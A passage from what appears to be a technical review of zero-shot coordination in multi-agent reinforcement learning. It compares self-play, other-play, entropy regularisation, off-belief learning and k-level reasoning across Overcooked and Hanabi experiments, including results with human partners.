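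Separate runs sometimes converge like this. *PopGen* (2026) describes five experiments, each with four self-play policies, in which agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. The policies together favoured all four landmarks in only one experiment. In another, all four policies settled on the same landmark, so agents from that group would almost always meet. In Overcooked, self-play pairs mostly loaded onions and rarely fetched dishes or scooped soup.

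Cramped Room shows a similar discrepancy. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, rebuilt the layout and trained a self-play agent that delivered about 7.5 dishes a round when paired with a copy of itself. It delivered far fewer when paired with a person, in a study that kept data from 23 people. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between separately trained programs in this layout. Some of the shortfall with people must come from their slower play, but McDonald and Gonzalez had no gold standard to show how much.

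### Kitchens that need a signal

Gessler and colleagues built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which playing well requires coordination. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and there are several recipes. A sign shows which dish to make, but in the test layouts only one cook can see it, so the other must work out the dish from that cook's actions.

In the first group of layouts, the informed cook can press a button that shows both cooks the recipe, for a small points penalty. Self-play agents learn to avoid the penalty by developing a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which a partner from another training run cannot read. The second group has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so new partners could build a code by trial and error during the round. The third group has neither the button nor this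 feedback, so the informed cook has to demonstrate the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Self-play agents did well with their own copies in all of these layouts. In the simpler button layout, they averaged 154 points with a copy and −55 in cross-play, where agents stalled or lost points by repeatedly delivering the wrong dish. Training from varied starting points barely changed the score with a copy and raised the cross-play score only to −17. In the simpler trial-and-error layout, it raised the cross-play score from −81 to −55. These agents still failed after practising in a wide range of situations because an agent can't learn what another pair's code means by practising with its own copy.

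In the simpler demonstration layout, varied starting points raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 for an agent paired with a copy of itself. An ingredient in the pot is part of the dish as well as a signal, so an agent with enough experience of half-filled pots may continue correctly without having agreed with its partner on what the ingredient signals. In the larger version, the score rose only from 40 to 60.

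These results show that conventions can cause failure in a kitchen where information is hidden, but not that they do so in the original five kitchens, where nothing is hidden. Gessler and colleagues also tested only programs, not people.

### Self-play across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout. At the end of their paper, they suggested that a single agent trained to work in arbitrary layouts might need more general ways of coordinating. They thought self-play could then become more viable, because the agent would have to learn the same protocols people use.

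Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first tested this on a simple grid where two agents score by standing on different green squares. In a fixed grid, self-play agents settle who goes where, but agents from different runs may choose the same square. An agent that trained with new positions every game cannot rely on a rule like "red goes up". Paired with unfamiliar partners on a grid it had never seen, it reached a normalised score of 0.931. An agent that always responded perfectly would have scored 0.955.

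For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, scatters pots, onions, plates and serving counters around them, and sometimes rotates the result. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training. After 3 billion timesteps of self-play, the agents had higher average cross-play scores in those five kitchens than specialists trained in each one, including specialists trained with varied partners. The specialists scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens.

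Kang and colleagues' tests are less favourable to the many-kitchen agents. In Coordination Ring, these agents averaged 175 in cross-play, against 41 for ordinary self-play and 166 for agents trained with a population of self-play partners. But they averaged only 52 in Counter Circuit, against the population method's 107, and 81 in Forced Coordination, against 140. Even with their own copies, they scored only 82 in Counter Circuit, about half of what ordinary self-play reached. The gap between their scores with copies and with other partners is small partly because they play any one kitchen less well.

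Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with people, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The many-kitchen agent, which had never seen either layout, scored higher with people than ordinary self-play or the population method. It scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play that mixes random moves into the partner's policy and trains a network to predict what the partner will do. But it collided with people least often, and participants rated it the most adaptive. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of the way is a norm that works in almost any kitchen, and that an agent may lose points by adapting to a person's poor plan.

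The first half of the prediction therefore held up, because self-play became a reasonable way to prepare agents for people once the kitchens varied enough. It is less clear whether the agents had learned people's own protocols. An agent can avoid bumping into someone without having learned a human convention, and the many kitchens also gave the agents experience of far more situations, which would help even if they had learned no human conventions.

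Later work shows that varied kitchens do not remove conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) placed agents from separate runs of many-kitchen self-play in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion in hand. Some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a grid version of the restaurant problem, where both agents must reach the same one of two goals, many-kitchen self-play handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. Changing the layout makes a rule about a particular square useless, but it does not help when every layout poses the same arbitrary choice.

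Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an agent in many kitchens with a range of these partners. When it played with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it outscored agents trained by many-kitchen self-play and by every other method they tested. Experience of different conventions plausibly helped, but the partners also varied in skill, and the new agent was also trained to predict the next state of the game. Removing that prediction task lowered cross-play scores, so the task may account for some of the improvement with people, but how much is unknown.

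### What the score measures

All these comparisons treat a higher score as better coordination. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption by counting how often one cook's action made the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. They called such a hand-over constructive if the object ended up in a delivered soup and the cooks were not just passing it back and forth. They recruited 36 students and used four agents that had trained with varied partners.

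In Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, human-agent teams that made more constructive hand-overs tended to score higher (r = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the correlation was only 0.19. When identical agents were paired in Counter Circuit, two of the methods both scored 120, but one had about ten constructive hand-overs per game and the other had fewer than two.

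People in Counter Circuit often tried to work with the agent and got no response. Depending on the agent, 70% to 98% of the openings people created, such as an onion left on the counter, went unused. In Forced Coordination the figure was 37% to 41%. These rates probably exaggerate how often the agents ignored someone, since people also put things down to free their hands.

A scripted partner removes that doubt because it followed a fixed plan of passing onions across the counter. With this partner, two of the four agents delivered no soup. Another scored 36 points with 0.6 constructive hand-overs per game, whereas an agent that played its part in the plan would have produced 4.4. These agents could not join in when their partner started the layout's more efficient method. This still doesn't settle whether they had a different convention or had never learned what to do with a counter full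 of onions.

The count is also an incomplete measure of coordination because it includes only objects that change hands. Two cooks who give way to each other perfectly in Coordination Ring would add nothing to the count by doing so.

People can also learn without raising their team's score. McDonald and Gonzalez had participants play 20 rounds with the same partner. Pairs of people improved steadily, but teams of a person and the agent did not, although the people changed what they did and delivered a growing share of the dishes. The agent could do most of the work alone, so whatever people learned about working with it made little difference to the team's score.

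### How much of the evidence concerns conventions

The clone-trained agent's partner exposed it to both human habits and unfamiliar situations. The experiment could not separate their effects, so the agent's success does not show that it had learned human conventions. A useful comparison would be an agent trained with a partner as erratic as the clone but unlike a person. E3T comes close because its partner's random moves are not based on human data, and it had the highest scores with people in Jha and colleagues' study. However, E3T also learns to predict its partner, and that study did not include a clone-trained agent. Another good test would be to pair people with Gessler and colleagues' agents trained from varied starting points, to see whether the improvement found when programs play together also occurs with people.

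For now, the evidence for conventions is strongest in Coordination Ring, where agents commit to a direction and a sizeable gap remains even after they have experienced a wide range of other states. Conventions are also a plausible explanation in Counter Circuit, where passing onions helps only if both cooks do it. In Forced Coordination, unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the gap that Gessler and colleagues measured. Cramped Room shows little sign of conventions, except that agents stick to one route. In Asymmetric Advantages, the unused pot could be a shared habit of self-play agents or the result of something their training didn't cover.

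The original kitchens thus give good evidence that agents should prepare for partners unlike themselves, but much weaker evidence that agents need to learn a convention.

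## Other-play: avoiding arbitrary choices between equivalent conventions

In Coordination Ring, going clockwise is as good as going anticlockwise, and two strangers have no basis in the kitchen's layout for choosing one over the other. Other-play, a training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, prepares agents for such choices without teaching them any human convention. It changes self-play so that an agent gains nothing from arbitrary choices that its partner might make differently.

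### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players earn the lever's value if they pick the same one, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the levers have no names or positions that both players know. The nine 1-point levers then look alike, and two players who each pick one of them match with probability 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one of its kind, so both players can identify it, and they score 0.9 if both choose it.

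Self-play never trains agents to choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1. Across 30 training runs, self-play agents learned to score 1 with copies of themselves but failed with agents from other runs. Other-play agents scored 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

A player needs very little confidence that the partner will choose the tenth lever to prefer it. Suppose the partner picks it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the tenth lever earns 0.9p on average and choosing any other earns (1 − p)/9, so the tenth is better once p exceeds about 0.11. With self-play partners, however, p is 0. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained as a best response to a population of self-play agents would choose one of the other nine.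 Other-play is therefore advice for both designers to follow, and it can be the wrong policy to use with a partner whose designer ignored it.

### Symmetries and the other-play objective

A symmetry φ relabels a game's states, actions and observations, one for one, without changing how the game works. Hu and colleagues require three equalities to hold for all states s and s′, joint actions a, observations o and players i:

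- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a): the relabelled actions lead to the relabelled next state with the same probability.
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s): they earn the same reward.
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i): each player is as likely to see the relabelled observation as the original one.

For a robot that has to reach the centre of a square room, mirroring the room from left to right is a symmetry if the actions "left" and "right" are swapped too. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways to rearrange the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. Ranks can't be swapped because their order matters.

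A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into a relabelled policy φ(π). Let the history τ be everything a player has seen and done so far. The relabelled policy takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes a after τ. If π responds to a red hint by playing the newest card, and φ swaps red and blue, then φ(π) responds to a blue hint by playing the newest card. These two conventions work equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. But rival conventions need not be related by a symmetry. In the 10-versus-8 game, no symmetry swaps methods A and B, because they give different rewards.

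Where self-play maximises J(π1, π2), other-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

E_φ [ J(π1, φ(π2)) ],

where E_φ is the average over all the game's symmetries, each with equal weight. A pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 on the self-play objective but only 1/9 on the other-play objective, because the relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. A pair that always pulls the tenth lever scores 0.9 on both, since no symmetry moves that lever.

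### Why designers without shared labels would choose it

The objective relabels only one of the players. Hu and colleagues prove that it nevertheless equals the score of a pair in which each player independently draws a random relabelling of its policy before the game. The proof uses two facts:

1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so J(π1, π2) = J(φ(π1), φ(π2)).
2. Combining one fixed symmetry with every symmetry in turn produces the same full set in a different order.

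By the first fact, applying the same symmetry φ1 to both players doesn't change the score, so the average of J(π1, φ2(π2)) over all φ2 equals the average of J(φ1(π1), φ1(φ2(π2))) over all φ1 and φ2. By the second fact, the combination of φ1 and φ2 is equally likely to be any symmetry, whatever φ1 is. It can therefore be replaced by a single random symmetry independent of φ1, which gives the average of J(φ1(π1), φ2(π2)) over all φ1 and φ2.

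Designers who share no labels are in this position. If a training method can produce a code based on red hints, it could equally well produce the same code based on blue ones, and nothing favours either. So whatever policy a designer has in mind, the partner meets a random relabelling of it. Other-play selects the policy that scores highest under those conditions. Hu and colleagues conclude that both designers using other-play is the best meta-equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by switching alone to another training method, and that no other pair of methods with this property scores higher.

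### Shuffling the colours in Hanabi

In practice, the software can sample symmetries at random instead of calculating the average over all of them. At the start of each training game, it draws a separate random rearrangement of the colours for each player, which determines how that player sees and names every colour. White cards might look red to Ada and green to Ben. If Ada tries to use "red" to mean "discard your oldest card", Ben receives a different colour from one game to the next and can't learn the code. He can still learn that a colour hint picks out certain cards and that those cards belong on the stack of the same colour, because this is true under every rearrangement.

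The shuffles must differ between the players. If both saw the colours rearranged in the same way, they would share labels again and Ada's code would work as before.

Hu and colleagues added the shuffling to an existing self-play method, the simplified action decoder (SAD). Hu and Foerster (2019) designed SAD, in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for a problem that arises when agents learn to signal. Agents need to try random moves to learn, but a partner learns nothing from random moves. During training, SAD therefore shows the partner both the move played and the move the agent currently rates best. Some agents also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

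The study trained 12 agents for each of four combinations of these ingredients, using four network designs and three runs of each.

| Training method | With own copy | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

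Other-play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered the agents' scores with their own copies. The auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped even more on its own than other-play did on its own. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. Among the agents trained with other-play but no auxiliary task, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, while those with more complex networks developed different strategies in different runs.

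Other-play also changed how the agents used hints. One plain SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but another SAD agent took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. The other-play agent mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a card was before giving a rank hint. Experienced players don't usually play this way, but Hu and colleagues found the strategy easy to understand.

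### A test with 20 people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and with no information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each bot, so that an unlucky deal would affect both bots.

People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play bot (1.18). They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and in 85% with the self-play bot. People scored higher with the other-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2 (p = 0.004). For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a hand-written agent designed to play with people averaged about 15 points.

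These averages use partial scoring. Only 3 of the self-play bot's games and 11 of the other-play bot's games ended with a life remaining, so under strict scoring the averages would have been at most 3.75 and 13.75.

The self-play bot looked like a good partner before it played with people. It scored 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The cross-play score was close to the 22.07 that the other-play agents averaged with one another. With people, the self-play bot scored 9.15. The drop from 20.99 understates the problem, because the cross-play figure probably follows Hu and Foerster's strict scoring.

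Agents from separate runs can evidently share habits that people lack, much as the Overcooked agents all used the same pot. They can also get good cross-play scores by avoiding the signals they disagree about. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, which averaged about 23.5 points with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The populations used colour hints in very different ways, but they rarely gave any, so the disagreement had little effect on their scores. People still found these agents hard to play with.

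The two bots in the human test differed in more than colour shuffling. Hu and colleagues downloaded the self-play bot from Hu and Foerster's published collection, but they trained the other-play bot themselves, with twice as much hardware for simulating games and a choice of four network designs. The other-play bot had also trained with the auxiliary task. It is unclear whether the self-play bot had, though its cross-play score is much more typical of agents that did. A cleaner test would have paired people with several agents from each of the last two rows of the table, which differ only in other-play.

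Even if the shuffling explains the whole difference, the result shows only that the other-play bot did better with people by relying less on conventions they had no way of knowing. The bot did not learn any human convention, so this is a narrower claim than the one under test.

Other-play agents also score much lower with human proxies than with each other. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), an other-play agent scored 24.14 with its own copy, 21.77 in cross-play and 8.55 with a clone of human play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, other-play agents scored 23.98 with copies, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 in teams that included human clones. The paper's own method, which starts from literal play, did better with the clones. As in Overcooked, people may do better than the clones because they adapt.

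### Conventions that survive the shuffle

Shuffling only prevents conventions that treat one colour differently from another. Two agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", and one of the other-play agents in Hu and colleagues' study learned this convention. Other-play agents also tend to mark playable cards with rank hints, which the partner answers by playing the newest card of that rank. Choosing the newest card is also a convention, as it is in the finesse.

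Some of the remaining trouble could come from imperfect training, since a network that sees shuffled colours doesn't necessarily learn to treat them all alike. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that guarantees equal treatment. It relabels the network's input with each symmetry in a chosen set, runs the network on each version, reverses the relabelling in the outputs and averages them. Applying the method with 10 of the 120 colour rearrangements to the 12 agents trained with SAD and other-play raised the average cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48 and reduced the share of games lost from 30.8% to 24.6%. Since the method would not change a network that already treated those symmetries alike, the improvement shows that shuffling colours in training had not fully taught the agents to do so.

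The improvement is small compared with the gap of more than eight points between these agents' scores in cross-play and with their own copies. Later work applied the same averaging, with all 120 rearrangements, to a different set of other-play agents and raised their median cross-play score only from 8.14 to 8.70. This suggests that most of the remaining failures come from conventions that treat the colours equally but still conflict.

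### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Treutlein and colleagues show that such conflicts can arise even with perfect training. In their two-stage lever game, two players choose between two identical levers, see each other's choice and then choose again. They score 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't. Their generalised version of other-play treats the players, as well as the levers, as interchangeable.

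In the first round the players can only guess, so they match half the time and expect 0. If they fail to match, they guess again. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Both plans earn 1 in the second round after a match, for an expected total of 0.5, and both are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after an initial match, and their expected total is −0.5. If half of all training runs produce each plan, the average total in cross-play is 0.

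Relabelling the levers cannot turn repeating into switching, because the relabelling applies to the whole game rather than to each round separately. Hu and colleagues implicitly assumed in their proof that only one policy maximises the objective. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties between policies like these, rather than poor training, may explain the eight-point gap in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues' remedy is for each designer to train several policies with other-play and keep the one that scores highest on a common tie-breaking function. After rewriting the game so that labels didn't matter, they used a neural network with fixed random weights to assign a number to each possible course of the game. Each policy's tie-breaking score was the average of these numbers over its games. When each designer chose from 32 policies, the selected agents came close to the best possible cross-play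 score in both test games. They also prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal in a formal version of the no-labels problem.

They see this success as a reason to change the problem. Designers who agree on a tie-breaking function have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A natural preference for simplicity would be less objectionable, and it might justify repeating a successful choice. Most people would presumably repeat it too, because a choice that has just worked stands out as a focal point, which a list of symmetries doesn't capture.

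Sometimes no reasonable tie-breaker exists. In a three-round game that Treutlein and colleagues also studied, one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. The optimal policies under other-play use this difference to decide which player should change levers after a mismatch, but either player could be the one to switch. Treutlein and colleagues think both should choose at random, although this earns less on the formal objective. They propose letting designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

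### People do share labels

Hu and colleagues assume that the players have no shared names for their options, but people usually have many. If the ten levers stood in a row, many people might choose the one at the left end. If a fraction f of people choose that lever and a fraction g choose the 0.9 lever, the left-hand lever is the better choice whenever f exceeds 0.9g. Other-play can't use this tendency if the designer has listed the other nine levers as interchangeable.

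Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained by self-play in separate runs would crash half the time when paired. If the penalty for slowing down is small, other-play would make them all slow down, which is sensible when robots meet for the first time and no rule applies. On a public road, however, drivers already have a convention about which side to use, and a robot that treats left and right as interchangeable ignores it.

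A designer could remove the left-right swap from the list of symmetries, but training would then settle on a side at random again. The designer would still need to find out which side people use.

The objection matters less in Hanabi, where ordinary human play often treats the colours alike. When Ada points to a playable red card and says "red", Ben's reasoning would be the same for any other colour. This may be why other-play helped in the test with people. But other-play only ensures that an agent's conventions treat the colours alike, which is also true of many conventions that people don't use.

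### Training without a list of symmetries

Other-play needs a designer to supply the symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but can be hard elsewhere. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026) give an example from OvercookedV2. They shuffled the two recipe ingredients, as Gessler and colleagues had done, but agents could still form conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. When the researchers also centred each agent's view on itself, other-play's cross-play score in one demonstration layout was 116.8, compared with the 47 Gessler and colleagues had reported.

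One alternative is to learn the relabellings. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, look for any relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones. All true symmetries of the game qualify, but so do some other relabellings. Suppose a pair earns 1 point immediately by both choosing option 0, or 1 point a step later by both choosing option 1. Swapping the options changes when the pair scores, so it isn't a true symmetry, but the total score stays the same. An other-play agent trained with this swap learns not to assume that its partner prefers either option.

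In Hanabi, each agent trained a small pool of self-play policies, learned 11 relabellings that preserved those policies' scores, and used these relabellings for other-play. The average cross-play score was 21.64, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour rearrangements and 4.02 for ordinary self-play. The method did much worse in OvercookedV2. It raised the cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8, but the agents' score with their own copies fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents had become bad at the task. The method also can't solve the two-stage lever game, because no relabelling of the levers turns repeating into switching.

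The other alternative is simpler. Many training methods give agents a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, to keep them from settling on one action too early. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove that a large enough bonus also prevents arbitrary choices. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a common-payoff game with hidden information.)

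If the bonus is large enough, training can settle on only one policy, whatever its starting point. That policy must treat symmetric options alike, because otherwise training could also settle on its relabelled version. The theorem covers policies stored as complete tables and training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also extended the result to the noisy, finite steps of real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present that result as a conjecture.

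The bonus leaves agents playing partly at random, so after training they switch to always choosing their most probable action. This worked extremely well in Hanabi.

| Players | Low bonus: own copy | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: own copy | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
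| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a different network design, the cross-play score for five players rose to 23.59. Training did not require specifying that the colours were interchangeable, and converging to a single solution also prevents ties between equally good policies.

The single resting point can be a poor policy, however. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can send one of two meaningless signals, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits for 1 point. A private code earns 10 with a copy of the same agent and −10 with a partner who uses the opposite code, whereas showing the animal reliably earns 7. With a large enough bonus, agents learn to show it. If Alice must give up 8 points instead of 3, showing the animal still earns 2, more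 than quitting, but no size of bonus leads agents to do it. A small bonus produces private codes, and a large one makes Bob's guesses so unreliable during training that Alice does better to quit. Similarly, in Yokai, another cooperative test environment, cross-play caught up with self-play only when the agents were too random to learn much.

Forkel and colleagues tested their agents only with one another. Their cross-play score of 24.45 is almost perfect, but the self-play bot's score of 20.99 did little to predict how well it would play with people.

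### When every option is equivalent

Other-play doesn't help when the players have to make an arbitrary choice. Benintendi and colleagues devised a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five, and each sees the colours and positions shuffled differently. No card stands out the way the 0.9 lever does. Other-play agents matched only at the rate expected by chance, even with copies of themselves. Agents with a high entropy bonus also did no better than chance in cross-play.

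People in this position could look at a card and see whether the other person looks at it too. Benintendi and colleagues imitate this by giving each agent a map of where its partner's network is attending, translated into the agent's own arrangement of the cards. They also train each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents have seven steps to settle on a card before choosing. Agents matched with their own copies 87% of the time and with agents from other runs 82% of the time.

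The comparison with other-play is somewhat unfair, because the ordinary other-play agents received no information about their partner during the game and could not have done better than chance. But agents that had the attention maps also stayed at chance without the training to attend to the partner's objects. With the maps but without other-play, agents matched perfectly with their own copies and only by chance with others, since they had gone back to rules such as always picking green.

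In the OvercookedV2 layout, the attention method scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 for other-play. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with programs. A person has no attention map to share, so using the method with people would require a substitute, such as eye tracking, and a way for people to tell what the agent was attending to.

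## Literal play and the measurement of conventions in Hanabi

Other-play still lets agents agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". Off-belief learning removes that kind of agreement too. It first trains an agent to take from a hint only what the rules guarantee, then reintroduces conventions one step at a time. Researchers have since used these agents as a baseline for measuring how heavily people rely on conventions.

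### Literal about the past, strategic about the future

Before choosing a move, a Hanabi player has to judge which cards they probably hold and what their partner will do next. Both judgements depend on the partner's policy. In self-play, the agent bases both on the policy it is still learning. How Ada should use the hint "red" and how Ben should read it then depend on each other, so training can settle on any meaning that the two share.

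Off-belief learning breaks this circle by using two policies. The agent interprets past moves as if everyone had followed a fixed policy π0, but plans as if everyone will follow π1, the policy it is learning, from now on. As before, τ is a player's history. Let x be a complete description of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of action a is then

Q(a | τ) = Σ_x P(x | τ, π0) · Q_π1(x, a).

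P(x | τ, π0) is the probability of x given τ if all past moves came from π0. Q_π1(x, a) is the expected score from taking action a in x when everyone follows π1 afterwards. The agent prefers the action with the highest value. In the theory, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small positive number, so tied actions are equally likely.

*Off-Belief Learning* proves that each π0 leads to exactly one π1. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move there is no future play to consider, and π0 fixes what the player believes, so the value of every action is determined. Those values determine the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Two designers who agree on π0 and T will therefore arrive at the same policy without discussing the game.

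The theorem requires players to take turns. When two friends choose between Luigi's and Fabio's at the same time, off-belief learning is identical to self-play and can settle on either restaurant. A designer can get around this by having one friend choose first in secret. Separately trained agents will then learn the same policy, but it may not be a good one. If π0 is random, the second friend has no idea where the first one went, so the unique policy is to pick a restaurant at random, and the friends meet only half the time.

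At level 1, π0 picks its moves at random. Ben can infer almost nothing from why a random player gave a hint, so he learns only which of his cards are red. In the earlier example, Ben holds a playable red 1 and an unplayable yellow 1. When Ada says "red", a level-1 Ben thinks there is a three in ten chance that the card is a 1, and usually doesn't play it. A level-1 Ada plans with π1, so she expects this and spends a second token to name the rank. She chooses her hints for the facts they reveal, not at random, knowing that Ben will use those facts well.

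Level 2 repeats the training with the level-1 policy as its π0. A level-2 Ben asks which cards would have led a level-1 Ada to say "red". Since level-1 players tend to share facts about useful cards, he becomes more confident that the card is playable. A level-3 player interprets moves as if a level-2 player had made them, and higher levels continue the pattern.

### When a private signal is worth the risk

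Forkel and colleagues' game about a cat and a dog shows the value of literal play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) call a similar version Cat & Dog in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. The two animals are equally likely. Alice's free signal is a light she can turn on or leave off. She can also show Bob the animal by removing a barrier, which deducts 5 points instead of 3. Bob gets 0.5 points for quitting instead of 1. Alice can still quit for 1 point, and Bob still gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

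Removing the barrier earns a sure 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose Alice signals instead, and Bob shares her code with probability p and otherwise reads it the opposite way. She can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, p is 0.5 and the signal is worth 0, less than quitting. With a partner who certainly shares the code, it is worth 10, twice as much as showing the animal. If removing the barrier costs c points instead of 5, the threshold becomes 1 − c/20, so a cheaper barrier demands more confidence in the code.

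*Off-Belief Learning* trained ten agents with each method. The self-play agents all learned to use the light, but it meant one thing in about half the runs and the opposite in the rest, so pairs from different runs scored either +10 or −10. Level-1 off-belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner. A level-1 Bob learns nothing from the light and would quit for 0.5, so Alice has no reason to use it, but Hayler and colleagues' language models often signalled anyway.

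The 0.75 threshold bears directly on whether an agent should follow a convention. An agent that knows its partner's code gives up 5 points by playing literally, but it should accept that loss to guard against a mismatch if it only hopes they share the code.

### K-level reasoning and why it first failed

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also starts from a random player. A level-1 player best-responds to a random player, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Unlike off-belief learning, both methods use the lower levels to predict a partner's future actions as well as to interpret past ones.

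This matters in Cat & Dog, where a level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among his three options even after seeing the animal. She therefore expects removing the barrier to earn −4.83 on average, so she quits. In the experiment, cognitive-hierarchy agents quit at level 1 and used private codes at higher levels. They never found the safe option of showing the animal, which is worthwhile only if Bob will use what he sees.

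Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi while developing other-play, and their agents never averaged more than 2.5 points in cross-play. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, because the method also fails in the lever game. Against a random partner, each of the nine identical 1-point levers earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9-point lever earns 0.09, so a level-1 player picks one of the nine.

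A year later, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* made the method work, mainly by training all the levels together instead of finishing each one before starting the next. Every level started out playing almost randomly, and a central server regularly sent each level an updated copy of the one below.

| Five levels of k-level reasoning | With own copy | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
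| Hu and colleagues' attempt | 7.22 | 2.04 |
| New attempt, one level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| New attempt, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| All together, plus a best response to the whole hierarchy | 23.40 | 23.29 |

Training the levels together cannot explain the whole improvement, because the new attempt scored 17.17 in cross-play even with the levels trained one at a time. The rise from 2.04 to 17.17 presumably comes from better software and training settings, which the paper does not test separately.

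The comparison between the two new attempts is cleaner. When the levels were trained in sequence, a level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had practised with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games in which it lost all three lives rose from 0.4% to 19.8%. With simultaneous training, the score fell only from 23.47 to 23.16, and the agent lost all three lives in 0.6% of games.

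A partner that keeps changing helps by showing the agent more situations and by making the partner's moves less informative, since the same move meant different things at different times. The agent therefore has to rely more on literal information. To check whether the moves were less informative, the researchers trained a network to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's moves. The network guessed less accurately when the moves came from snapshots taken throughout training than when they came only from the finished agent.

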